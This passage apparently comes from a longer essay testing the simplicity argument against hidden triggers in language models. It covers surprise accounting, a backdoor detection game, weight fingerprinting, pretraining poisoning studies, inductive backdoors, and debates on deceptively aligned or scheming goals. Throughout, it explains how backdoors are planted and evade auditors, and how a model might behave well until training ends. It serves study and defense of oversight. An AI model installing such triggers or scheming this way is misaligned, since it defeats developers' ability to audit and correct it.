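Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, applied the structure function to language models. A small model should use its bits for syntax, which helps in every sentence. Larger models should add common facts and then rarer ones, and whatever a model can't store remains in its loss. Under their assumptions, the best possible model with C bits of capacity learns roughly the C most common facts and almost nothing about the rest. They tested this by training models on invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Models of each size failed to learn facts below a certain frequency, even facts that had appeared many times in training. When everyone appeared equally often, the loss stayed nearly flat as model size increased, then dropped sharply at a critical size.

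So the stored facts are arbitrary in content, but which ones get stored depends on how often the training text repeats them. Learning the general rules well does not remove the need to store these facts, as *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) also argues. The dependence on repetition is not visible in the finished network. If x is the network itself, a short model would be "all networks with these general mechanisms and some table of facts", and the particular table would be the remainder. A planted trigger would also be in the remainder, alongside the founding years. This is the camouflage form of the objection in Kolmogorov's terms.

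### Why the size of the bulk cancels

Someone who defends the simplicity argument has a good reply to the claim that stored facts make hidden triggers more likely. Suppose training favors networks in proportion to 2^(−length), as the simplicity argument says in its cleanest form. Take a network of length L, and compare it with the same network plus an addition whose marginal cost is Δ bits. If the addition makes no difference to the training loss, the ratio of their probabilities is

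2^(−(L + Δ)) / 2^(−L) = 2^(−Δ)

L cancels, so the penalty on the addition is the same whether the network has a thousand bits or 14 billion, which is what a model with 7 billion parameters could hold at two bits each.

The training data enter the calculation in the same units. A network that leaves b bits of loss on the training text gives that text a probability of 2^(−b). If an addition saves s bits each time it is relevant, and it is relevant n times, the ratio becomes

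2^(ns − Δ)

Training keeps the addition when the total saving ns exceeds Δ. A 9-bit founding year that appears 50 times saves up to 450 bits and adds 9 to the description length, so the ratio is 2^441 in favor of storing it. Attaching the year to the right town might take another ten or twenty bits, which makes no practical difference. A 60-bit trigger, perhaps a short phrase and a pointer to a behavior the network already has, saves nothing if the phrase never appears in training. The ratio is then 2^(−60), or about one in a billion billion.

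Whether training favors the trigger therefore depends on the 60 bits it adds and the zero bits it saves, not on the 14 billion bits already in the network. Each founding year the network stores has already saved several times as many bits as it takes up, but those savings don't offset the trigger's 60 bits.

This reply requires the trigger to be absent, or almost absent, from the training text. In Donoway and colleagues' account, a rule that saves s bits on a fraction π of inputs saves only πs bits per example on average, which is tiny when those inputs are rare. But the savings add up over the entire dataset. If the trigger phrase occurs naturally in one document in a billion and the stored response saves 40 bits each time, a training set of ten billion documents gives a saving of 400 bits, well above the 60 bits needed to store the behavior. Two occurrences would be enough. Larger training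 sets therefore favor storing behavior for rarer conditions. Marty and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their experiments and suggest that limiting the data can keep a network from adopting complicated cues that fail elsewhere.

### What survives of the objection

The penalty of 2^(−Δ) applies to one particular addition, but people who worry about hidden triggers worry about any harmful one, and bits that only choose between equally harmful triggers don't lower the chance that the network has one of them. Suppose that 40 of the trigger's 60 bits specify the phrase and the other 20 specify the behavior. If all 2^40 possible phrases would be equally bad, the chance that some phrase sets off this behavior is about 2^40 × 2^(−60) = 2^(−20), or one in a million. If a thousand different behaviors of this length would be harmful, the chance that the network has one of them rises to about one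 in a thousand.

Kraft's inequality, a standard result that Vereshchagin and Vitányi use, limits this. By this inequality, the sum of 2^(−K(x)) over all strings x is at most one, and the same bound applies to the sum over all possible additions to a given network. So, up to the constant from before, networks with a useless addition are together no more likely than the network without one. In most of them, the addition would also be harmless, such as an odd response to a misspelled word. The strength of the simplicity argument then depends on what share of short additions would be harmful, and I don't know of any estimate of that share.

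The limit may not hold for real networks. When Mingard and colleagues drew a network's weights from a wide enough distribution, the number of complicated functions grew faster than the probability of each one fell, so most draws gave a complicated function. The penalty also depends heavily on the slope a in their fitted formula, 2^(−aK + b). With a slope of one half, the 60-bit trigger is penalized by 2^(−30), or about one in a billion. Summing over the 2^40 phrases would give about 1,000, so a network with some such trigger would be more likely than a clean one.

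It is also unclear which language to count the 60 bits in. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so has some simplicity bias. The article expresses skepticism that the random-weight experiments reveal a preference for simplicity in the universal sense. One could define length so that the formula 2^(−Δ) is exactly right for a given architecture and training method, but then a trigger would not be guaranteed to be long. Musat mentions a proposal to fix this by measuring program length relative to all the information available beforehand. For a network that has already learned a lot, this resembles the marginal description length.

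Musat's theorem about small weights does not settle the matter for additions this short, because 60 extra bits are far too few to show up in a relationship between total weight size and total complexity. Ebtekar and colleagues consider it an open question whether networks favor all short programs.

Training can also leave capacity that a new mechanism could use with almost no penalty. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes a language model with 30 million parameters in which 24% of the units in one type of layer were nearly unused at the end of training. The model was trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and a form of weight decay. Balancing the decay across the units left only 1.3% nearly unused, and the model predicted better. AdamW, which applies the decay separately from the adjusted steps and has long been a common choice for language models, left 0.9%.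 In the first model, a new mechanism could have used the idle units without displacing anything useful. But weight decay would keep shrinking its weights if the mechanism never reduced the loss, so spare capacity doesn't remove the penalty altogether.

A mechanism may also remain because it was useful earlier. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied small transformers that learned to tell whether a sequence of brackets matches up. On unfamiliar sequences, some of them looked only at the first bracket. This rule accepts all the correct sequences but also half of the incorrect ones. The models were highly accurate on sequences like those in training, so they can't have been using the rule there. The likely explanation is that the rule helped early in training and that the models later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar inputs. This happened only in one-layer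 models trained without weight decay, which supports the idea that weight decay removes mechanisms that are no longer useful. This is a toy example, but it has the structure that premise 3 is supposed to exclude, because a mechanism that nobody planted controlled behavior on unfamiliar inputs while having no detectable effect on the training data.

The last surviving part of the objection concerns measurement. Sixty bits are about 4 parts in a billion of a 14-billion-bit network. If someone could measure total length to within 1%, the error would be 140 million bits, enough to hide some 2.3 million triggers of this size. Real measurements are nowhere near that good. Yang and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers and found a correlation of 0.92 between their estimate of length and the gap between training and test performance, which makes it a useful way to rank networks. But in a second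 set of 99 networks, three got a negative length. (These three had barely learned their training data.)

Measuring the marginal description length directly would avoid this problem, but that requires comparing a network with the addition to one without it, and an auditor usually has only one of them.

### Surprise accounting

ARC has proposed a way to apply the same bookkeeping to explanations of a network. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the quality of an explanation is a number of bits:

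total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation

The first term counts the choices made in constructing the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the behavior would still be by chance, given the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation. ARC does not require an explanation to be a proof. Parts of a network can be treated as unrelated until someone points out a relationship, and the estimate is then revised.

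ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, with two halves that read the same eight inputs and a final gate that combines them. It looks random, yet it outputs TRUE on all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output is as uncertain as a coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. Given this explanation, the behavior has a surprise of 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits, for a total of about 107.25 bits.

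The NOT gates also have a pattern. In the first layer, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the corresponding place in the other half has none, and in later layers the two halves agree. Stating this for 15 pairs of positions takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to about 78%, but so far the total falls only slightly, to 107.17 bits.

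Finally, every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other. Stating this takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. Together, the patterns mean that one half always computes the opposite of the other. Either a statement or its opposite is true, so the final OR must output TRUE. No surprise remains, so the total is 23 bits, down from 256.

ARC then asks whether 23 bits is the best possible, and answers by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random, copying it in negated form and joining the halves with an OR. A random circuit of the same shape would satisfy all 23 conditions about once in 2²³ tries. The explanation accounts for exactly these 23 bits of selection, so there is no reason to expect a shorter one.

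The test gives a sensible answer for memorized facts, a case that ARC raises itself. When a network has memorized a list of facts, ARC considers a lookup table a good enough explanation unless one based on how the network generalizes has a lower total surprise. For the 1,000 founding years, guessing all 50,000 mentions correctly would have a surprise of 450,000 bits. A table of years brings the total down to 9,000. The training text determined which of 2^9,000 possible tables the network learned, so the optimization also comes to 9,000 bits, and an auditor could stop looking for a better explanation.

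A trigger would fail the same test. If an auditor's explanation needed a 60-bit entry for a phrase that never occurs in the training text, ordinary training would have provided no optimization to match it. Either someone tampered with the model, or the entry has an origin that the explanation doesn't cover, like the leftover bracket rule. An auditor could therefore use surprise accounting to separate two entries that look equally arbitrary, based on where each came from.

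An auditor can only account for behavior that someone has observed, and the trigger has no effect on ordinary inputs. Including the trigger in an explanation of the network's ordinary behavior makes the explanation 60 bits longer without explaining anything more. The same calculation that implies training is unlikely to produce the trigger also implies that the auditor's best explanation omits it. Assuming a lack of structure by default makes this problem worse, because the default leaves out relationships like the one between an odd phrase and a response.

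ARC intends to fit the explanation alongside the model during training, so that the explanation reflects how the model came to be, including any backdoors. When it published the idea, ARC had worked through only small cases like the circuit. The method also depends on the choice of description language. The OR gate takes one bit to describe only if the choice is between AND and OR and both are equally likely, and there is no equally obvious list of alternatives for a language model's weights.

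## A hidden trigger as one more entry in a table of facts

An auditor who knows where each stored entry came from can tell a trigger from a founding year. An auditor who has only the finished network must judge by the entries themselves, and according to the camouflage form of the objection, that can't work. The claim runs as follows:

1. A trigger and its response have the same form as a stored fact, which is a key (a town's name) with a value attached to it (a year).
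2. The entries in a table of arbitrary facts do not predict one another.
3. So nothing in the table marks one entry as foreign.

The simplest triggers closely resemble memorized facts. A model that answers one odd phrase with one fixed sentence has stored a key and a value. The comparison is looser when the trigger is a rule that covers many inputs, such as "any request in legal language", because the model then has no list of keys. It is also looser when the response is a general change in behavior, such as agreeing to requests the model would otherwise refuse, because the value is then a reference to some mechanism elsewhere in the network.

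One entry is no help in predicting another only if their content is arbitrary. The facts about the invented people in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments were exactly that, and founding years are roughly so. But most towns in Nebraska were founded within the same few decades, so an entry that gave one of them the year 1340 would stand out. How well a planted entry is hidden therefore depends on how well its content fits with related entries.

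Even if both premises are true, the conclusion applies only to the table's contents. The network might still store a planted entry more firmly than the others, or in a different place.

### The detection game

Whether anyone can detect a changed entry has an exact answer in a simplified setting. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, studies a game between an attacker and a defender who both know a class F of functions that return yes or no for each input.

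1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and a function f from F.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger x*.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a second function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, and it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs from the distribution.
4. A coin flip decides what the defender receives: either f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender must work out which.

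The defender can read the full description of the function and run it on as many random inputs as they like. They judge one input at a time, as someone monitoring a deployed model would. This is easier than deciding whether a model contains a backdoor at all, which can be infeasible if the backdoor is cryptographic.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is drawn at random. If the attacker could pick it, they would take any two functions that agree almost everywhere, choose an input on which they differ, and call either function the original. The attacker must also choose f before seeing x*. Suppose F contains the functions that answer yes on exactly one input. An attacker who saw x* early could choose an f that answers yes only on x*, and then an f* that answers yes only on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that answers yes on one random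 input, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess.

The outcome depends on the VC dimension d of the class, its capacity to label inputs arbitrarily. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best chance of winning that a defender with unlimited computation can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d. Their proof puts the constant between roughly one half and 15. With d = 1,000 and a tolerated disagreement of one in a million, the best defender wins somewhere between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time. Once ε reaches 1/(d − 1), an attacker can hold every defender to a coin flip.

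### A random table and a cutoff

Suppose the function answers "was this town founded before 1850?" for n towns, and a fair coin decided each answer. The class contains every possible table of answers, so its VC dimension is n. All towns come up equally often. The attacker flips the answer for one randomly chosen town, so the altered function disagrees with the original on a fraction ε = 1/n of inputs.

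The camouflage claim is a theorem because the changed table is exactly as random as the original. Before the flip, each of the 2ⁿ possible tables has the same probability. Flipping the answer for a given town swaps the tables in pairs, so they remain equally probable, whichever town was drawn. In both cases the defender sees a random table and a random town, and wins exactly half the time, regardless of computing power. The same is true with 512 possible years in place of yes and no, if the attacker replaces one year with another at random.

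A defender can win most games and still do no better than guessing on the table's entries. Christiano and colleagues' proof gives each entry a small probability and puts the rest on a single uninformative input. If questions about towns make up 1% of all inputs, the defender can win 99.5% of games, because the input is nearly always the uninformative one. When a town does come up, the defender still has to guess. A phrase that never appears in ordinary text is an even more extreme case, since a random draw would almost never select it as the trigger. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about such phrases.

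The opposite extreme is a function that ranks 1,000 towns by population and answers "large" for every town above a cutoff, where the attacker can change only the cutoff. The VC dimension is 1, because a cutoff can give either answer for a single town but can't call the smaller of two towns large and the bigger one small. To flip the answer for a random town, the attacker has to move the cutoff past it, which also flips every town in between, about 250 on average if the cutoff starts in the middle. If the attacker may change only one answer in a thousand, they can flip the chosen town only when it is one of the two next to the cutoff. A defender who never raises an alarm wins 99.9% of these games.

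Language models contain both kinds of content. A grammar rule is more like the cutoff, because a change that affects one sentence will tend to affect many. Founding years are more like the table. If a network can store any combination of answers to N unrelated yes-or-no questions, its VC dimension is at least N by definition, so a network that can store many facts must have a large VC dimension. ARC treats the VC dimension of a neural network as similar to its number of parameters.

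However, the VC dimension is a property of the whole class, so a network that stored no facts would have the same VC dimension as one full of them. The theorem also assumes the worst possible f. If the original function is a plain cutoff and the attacker adds a single exception, a defender who expects simple functions can spot the exception even when the class is enormous. The defender is helpless only where the original answers were arbitrary. Stored facts can therefore camouflage a trigger, but only if it looks like one of them.

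ARC also argues that ε is small in practice. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a VC dimension d of about the same size, and 20 training tokens per parameter, bad behavior on one token in 7 billion would occur about 20 times during training, and gradient descent would push against it each time. Behavior that survives should therefore be rarer than 1/d, which makes detection possible in principle. But the surviving behavior would then occur only on rare inputs, where a defender can do badly with little effect on its average performance.

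### Distillation and voting

The defender's winning strategy uses distillation, which means training a new model (the student) to imitate an existing one. The defender uses the function they received to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, trains a student on those examples alone, and runs the student on the suspicious input. They repeat this many times with fresh examples and take a majority vote of the students' outputs. If the vote differs from the function's output on the suspicious input, they flag that input.

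The sample must be small enough that most students get no examples of the backdoor, but large enough for them to learn the original function. With 1/(5ε) examples, the chance that a sample includes any input on which f and f* differ is at most one in five, so most students predict what the original function would have answered. A student trained on about m examples can err on up to a share d/m of new inputs, so the method needs 1/(5ε) to be much larger than d. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, each student gets 200,000 examples and errs on at most about 0.5% of inputs.

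On the random table, the defense fails because it raises false alarms. With ε = 1/n, a student sees at most a fifth of the towns and has to guess the others, so the vote contradicts the model about as often on a genuine entry as on the flipped one. If the entries were years instead of yes or no, the vote would contradict the model on nearly every entry the students hadn't learned. Famous facts would be safe because they come up often enough for the students to learn them, but the defense could not tell an obscure founding year from a backdoor.

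The method is also slow, because the learning algorithm in the proof takes exponential time. A fast learner for a class of functions also gives a fast defense for that class, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defense exists for functions as varied as those that neural networks can compute.

Christiano and colleagues find a different kind of defense for decision trees, which answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about an input. The defender only counts how many questions the tree asked about the suspicious input. A tree of moderate size answers most inputs after a few questions, so a hidden exception needs an unusually long path. The test doesn't work on a tree that stores a table, because the tree has an endpoint for every town, all at about the same depth. Flipping the answer at one endpoint also changes a larger share of the tree's answers than the theorem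 allows.

A hidden exception does not need a table. The paper includes a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that agrees with a very simple formula on every input except one. On random inputs, every gate in Read's formula receives each combination of its inputs at least one-eighth of the time. No step is reserved for the trigger, so an auditor looking for rarely used parts would find none.

The game was meant to help explain deceptive alignment, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that distillation and voting would work against a deceptively aligned model. In the game, the students learn the original behavior because they avoid a randomly chosen trigger. A deceptively aligned model would infer from whatever clues were present that training had ended. A student trained from scratch might learn the same reasoning, since ordinary training produced it in the original model. ARC adds that other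 ways of pulling a model back toward "normal" functions might even favor such reasoning, if pursuing goals is a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives.

So the defense raises too many alarms for a trigger stored as a table entry, but it might raise none for a trigger the model reasons out, because the students and the model would agree.

### Entries added to real models

Real networks take in planted entries easily, and some of the best evidence comes from a harmless use. Before releasing a model's weights, a company can train the model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, so that it can later prove that somebody else's service runs on those weights. Researchers call such a pair a fingerprint, and it works the same way as a backdoor.

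Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, added 24,576 fingerprints to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, without a significant drop in its average score on six standard tests. Earlier methods had added about a hundredth as many. Each fingerprint paired a key, 16 tokens of natural English, with a one-token response that was possible but unlikely under the original model, with an average probability of 0.014.

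A probability of 0.014 corresponds to about 6 bits, so the responses come to roughly 150,000 bits, not counting what the model needs to recognize the keys. If a model of this size stored only a twentieth of a bit of fact per parameter, it would hold 400 million bits, and the fingerprints would add about 0.04% to that.

Less plausible entries are harder to add without damaging the model. When the response to a natural key was a token drawn at random, the model's scores dropped significantly once there were more than 256 such pairs. Nasery and colleagues suggest that a very improbable answer to an ordinary sentence requires larger changes to the model. Keys made of random words did little damage, but anyone filtering the prompts would notice them. The natural-key pairs that did little damage were the ones closest to what the model already expected, which fits the point about the Nebraska town.

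Fingerprints also fade. After further training on ordinary instructions, the model still gave the right response to 77% of 1,024 fingerprints and to a little over 60% of 8,192. As the number of fingerprints rose, the share that survived kept falling, although the total that survived kept growing. Models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters gave similar results, and models from two other families, Gemma and Mistral, lost around 5% of their test performance. Further training should weaken a fingerprint more than a founding year, because founding years come up in ordinary text from time to time and fingerprints never do.

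Planted pairs can also stand out statistically. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, found that models are overconfident about planted responses they have memorized. This weakens the claim that planted pairs are camouflaged among ordinary facts, though a founding year repeated thousands of times in the training text might produce the same overconfidence. An auditor who can compare the model with a clean original has a better chance of finding a trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked tokens by how the weights of small fine-tuned models had changed. One of the trigger's tokens came first in all 14 ordinary cases, though an attacker who knew the test could defeat it.

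Fingerprinting alters a finished model, but attackers who can only publish text on the web have to rely on pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of general text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch to find out how much text such an attacker would need. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. Their training text included 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a certain phrase to gibberish.

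At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase, but 100 were not. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The effect depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the text.

This agrees with the rule that training keeps an addition when its total saving ns exceeds its length Δ, because neither ns nor Δ depends on the amount of other text. But the rule predicts that far fewer documents would be enough. If each document saved ten bits, 100 documents would save 1,000 bits, far more than a 60-bit trigger adds. Gradient descent seems to need many more exposures than the rule requires, as it did with the invented biographies.

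Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German, and again when they fine-tuned two finished assistants, even as they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The models behaved normally without the trigger, and mostly did so when given similar-looking phrases. The trigger therefore worked much like a key in a table, which has to match to retrieve an entry.

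All of these behaviors were simple, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive post-training, the phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They planted an association between a cue and a harmful action in pretraining, then gave the models clean post-training as command-line assistants. The association survived and was stronger in larger models. With a cue that could occur in ordinary use, the largest model took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest. With a rare, strange cue, the largest model reached only 10.5%. The models almost never took the action without the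 cue, and did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests.

These figures come from poisoning 0.1% of the training text, or about 100 million tokens. That is more than 200 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained. The largest model still showed some effect when 0.0005% of the training text was poisoned.

In most of Hu and colleagues' comparisons, documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked better than documents that demonstrated the behavior. So a model can learn a conditional behavior from text that states it, much as it learns a founding year. This is good evidence that a trigger can have the form of a fact, even when the response is an action.

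A trigger that is a rule is much harder for the attacker to hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Kaneko proves that a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can learn any trigger rule that such an attacker can install. Training on the attacker's examples produces a model that applies the rule, so the same training on the defender's examples does too. In Christiano and colleagues' game, by contrast, the attacker chooses the changed function directly and can therefore use cryptographic tricks.

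Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of numbers as inputs and 10,000 triggers. One rule depended on a single secret position in the list. The attacker's models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it almost as well. A second rule mixed all the positions using secret weights and was too hard to learn. The attacker's models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, but both sides did no better than chance on new lists.

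With the second rule, the models had memorized a table. Knowing ten thousand entries didn't help predict the next one, just as in the game with random answers. But this limited the attacker, because only the exact triggers from training worked. Kaneko's defender also has to obtain some triggers first, and an auditor looking for one camouflaged entry has none.

### Entries that nobody planted

Someone planted every one of these entries, which is a serious objection to drawing conclusions about ordinary models. Premise 3 of the simplicity argument is false for planted entries, but it still holds for a phrase that the training data never mention. Networks evidently have room for such entries, but that does not cause ordinary training to create one. The objection seems right, so unplanted entries would come mainly from accidents in the training data.

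A hidden trigger might form by accident from spam, boilerplate and corrupted files, which repeat odd phrases with odd continuations. If the number of documents matters and their share of the training data does not, a phrase that appears with the same continuation in a few hundred documents might become an entry however large the training set is. The model's response would be whatever followed the phrase on the web, so most such entries should be useless and only a few harmful.

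Coincidences in the training data can also create triggers. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which studies models that analyze program code, discusses "natural backdoors", trigger-like weaknesses that emerge from benign training data. Earlier researchers found them in normally trained models, including models for code, though work on code is still limited. Hypothetically, if most of the insecure programs in a training set happened to use the same variable name, that name alone might make a model judge a safe program insecure. Such a trigger is much more plausibly accidental than a secret phrase. It is also less well hidden, because an auditor could find the pattern in the data.

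Text about AI systems might also have an effect. The web contains plenty of fiction and speculation about systems that behave well under observation and badly afterward, and Hu and colleagues found that models can learn a rule from plain statements of it. But their documents all stated the same specific rule and made up a thousandth of the training text. Scattered, contradictory stories are a much weaker source, and a model could learn that such stories exist without acting on them.

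In all three cases, an auditor with the training text could trace the entry to something in it. This isn't possible with deceptive alignment, because a model that infers whether it is still in training needs no stored phrase, and the table may have no entry to find.

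## Goals and triggers described in terms the model already knows

A model that infers whether it is still in training uses concepts it already has. The raw-material form of the objection extends this to hidden behavior in general. Language models learn concepts such as dates, rudeness, lying and villainy because they help predict text. A trigger or goal that only refers to one of these concepts may add a few dozen bits, even if the concept itself took a million bits to store.

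A random password or the condition "any date after 2030" could trigger the same behavior. A password of 12 characters from a set of 64 takes 72 bits to specify, and nothing the model has learned makes it shorter. If the model has half a million concepts, about as many as a large dictionary has words, picking out "today's date" takes 19 bits. Choosing a year from a range of 64 takes 6 more, and choosing "after" instead of "before" takes one, so the date condition takes 26 bits in total. If each bit halves the probability, the date condition is about 70 trillion times more likely to arise than that particular password. Neither trigger helps the model fit its training data, so the simplicity argument counts against both, but much less against the date.

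The date condition is also easier to discover. A tester could find it by asking the same question with a handful of dates, but could find an arbitrary phrase, such as the "Quartz ledger:" in one of Khilar's examples, only by guessing it. More generally, there are fewer conditions with short descriptions than with long ones, so a tester can try a larger share of the short ones.

Goals can also be specified in fewer bits when they refer to something the model already knows. Forty unrelated yes-or-no preferences take 40 bits to specify. The villain of a famous novel has hundreds of preferences, habits and opinions, but a model trained on text about him could refer to all of them in about 20 bits.

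### Hubinger's split and Carlsmith's estimates

Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the transcript of a talk, applies this reasoning to whole models. Hubinger divides a model into a world model (what it has learned about how things work), an optimization procedure (its way of finding actions that achieve a goal) and an objective (the goal itself). Its description length is then a sum:

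K(model) = K(world model) + K(optimization procedure) + K(objective)

Hubinger doesn't expect real networks to divide this neatly, but finds the picture easy to analyze. He assumes that training is hard enough that a successful model must understand the world well, including what its developers want. All successful models then have about the same world model and procedure, so those terms cancel, as the size of the network does in the marginal-cost calculation. Only the objectives differ:

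- A model that wants exactly what its developers want needs their whole goal written into it.
- A model that wants "whatever the developers want" needs a correct reference to the developers and their wishes. This can go wrong, as when a duckling takes the first thing it sees for its mother.
- A deceptively aligned model can want anything at all in the long run, such as gold coins, because any such goal gives it a reason to behave well until training ends.

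The simplest long-term goal stays equally short however complicated the developers' wishes are, so Hubinger concludes that deception wins on simplicity.

In a comment on the talk, Robert Kirk uses the raw-material claim to argue against this conclusion. To behave well in training, the deceptive model also needs a full representation of what the developers want and some way to refer to it. An honest model could use the same reference as its goal. Each model would then store the developers' wishes once, in its world model, and have a short goal.

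Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save, assuming a trillion-parameter model that uses at most 1% of its parameters to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. That is at most 10 billion parameters, or an average of at most a million per concept. With half a million concepts, the average would be at most 20,000, so Carlsmith considers a million a generous limit. Even a goal that took one parameter instead of a million would save only about a millionth of the model's parameters.

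By the same reasoning as Kirk's, a scheming model can't make even that saving, so it can save only by having a shorter reference to its goal. Carlsmith imagines the concepts in a numbered list, with "pleasure" at 15 and "wabi-sabi", the Japanese appreciation of imperfect beauty, at 125,355. Referring to wabi-sabi then takes about 13 more bits than referring to pleasure. To set an upper limit on the difference, he assumes the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own label, so an average reference needs at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, an honest goal with an average reference needs at most about 50 more parameters than the simplest scheming goal, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

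Carlsmith therefore thinks a slightly shorter or longer description has little effect on whether training favors hidden goals over honest ones. He finds the most convincing reason for training to favor simple algorithms is that they leave parameters free for other work, and 50 parameters in a trillion can do almost no work.

This conclusion depends on why training favors simplicity. In the cleanest form of the simplicity argument, each additional bit halves a network's probability, so 50 bits change it by a factor of a million billion, however small a share of the network they are. Carlsmith does not assume this halving law. In one of his examples, the developers' intended goal is at location 12,634 and some scheming goal is among the first 100. The scheming goal then saves at least 7 bits, a negligible share of capacity, but under the halving law this would make it over a hundred times more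 probable. Nobody has measured whether real networks need fewer bits to refer to some concepts than to others.

A strong preference for short references also implies that a model that spent its whole training collecting gold coins should end up wanting to maximize hydrogen, if that happened to have the shortest reference of any long-term goal. Carlsmith doubts this and expects goals to depend more on what came up in training. But if frequent use makes a concept easier to refer to, the intended goal would become easier to refer to as well.

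### The dispute over goal slots

These calculations treat the goal as a separate part that could change while the rest of the model stayed the same. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) argue that there is little reason for training to produce such a "goal slot". A system that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for the goal it has, and training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts. In their view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and "goal" is a label for the resulting pattern of behavior.

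Belrose and Pope also doubt that an explicit objective inside a network would control what the whole system does. In their example, a hospital system has a language model propose N plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. As N grows, they expect plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than plans that blackmail the hospital into canceling surgery. The system contains a reference to malpractice suits, but that doesn't make avoiding them its goal in any general sense.

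Carlsmith replied under the essay that people buy plane tickets to New York because they want to go there, and that they represent this goal explicitly. A model that planned the way people do would have goals in the same sense. He agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if a model's goals are only a loose description of its behavior.

Hubinger's reply depends on the number of scheming goals. Suppose, for illustration, that the honest goal takes 20 bits to specify, that "something in the long run" takes 12, and that saying what that something is takes 15 more. Any one scheming goal then takes 27 bits and is 128 times less probable than the honest goal. But as with equally harmful trigger phrases, the probabilities of all the scheming goals add up, so the 15 bits that only choose among them drop out. Their combined probability is about 2⁻¹², or 256 times that of the honest goal.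 One of the essay's writers answered that reasoning about programs on an idealized computer tells us little about neural networks. The argument also needs the honest goal to take more than the 12 bits that all scheming goals share, which could easily be false if Kirk is right that honest goals are short references too.

A scheming model may need more than a reference to its goal. It must reason that behaving well now will serve the goal later, and judge when it is safe to stop. Carlsmith suggests that this reasoning could take parameters of its own. If it took more than about 50, it would cancel the largest reduction in parameters he allows for a simpler goal. Hubinger thinks deception takes extra computation but not extra parameters, since a model that can already plan can derive "behave well for now" each time it runs. That seems right for a model that plans well in general. Hubinger grants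 that pressure for fast computation would work against deception, but he expects developers to avoid it because the smallest networks that fit their training data tend to do badly on new data.

The goal-slot objection applies less to triggers, because a condition such as "the user is rude" needs only a part of the network that reads an existing representation and changes the output. But Belrose and Pope also point out that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, which is a difficulty for triggers too, since a hidden switch makes a small change in input cause a large change in output.

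### Inductive backdoors

Experiments have shown that training can create such switches and that the model can fill in much of their content. In an ordinary backdoor, the poisoned examples contain the exact trigger, whereas in what Jan Betley and colleagues' *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025) calls an inductive backdoor, the model gets the trigger or the behavior by generalizing from the examples. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that, in that work, training a model on archaic bird names moved it toward a 19th-century persona. Most of what such a character would say is not in a list of bird names, so it must come from the model's background knowledge. According to Saxena's *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues also attached formatting tags to harmless facts about Hitler and mixed them with 97% ordinary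 data. The trained model became broadly harmful, but only when the tags were present.

In the 2026 follow-up *Story Imprinting*, the trigger also has no fixed wording. The experimenters fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 short stories about one person advising another. In 100 of the stories, the adviser is helpful until the other person insults them, then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. All the characters are human, and the model was trained to write the stories.

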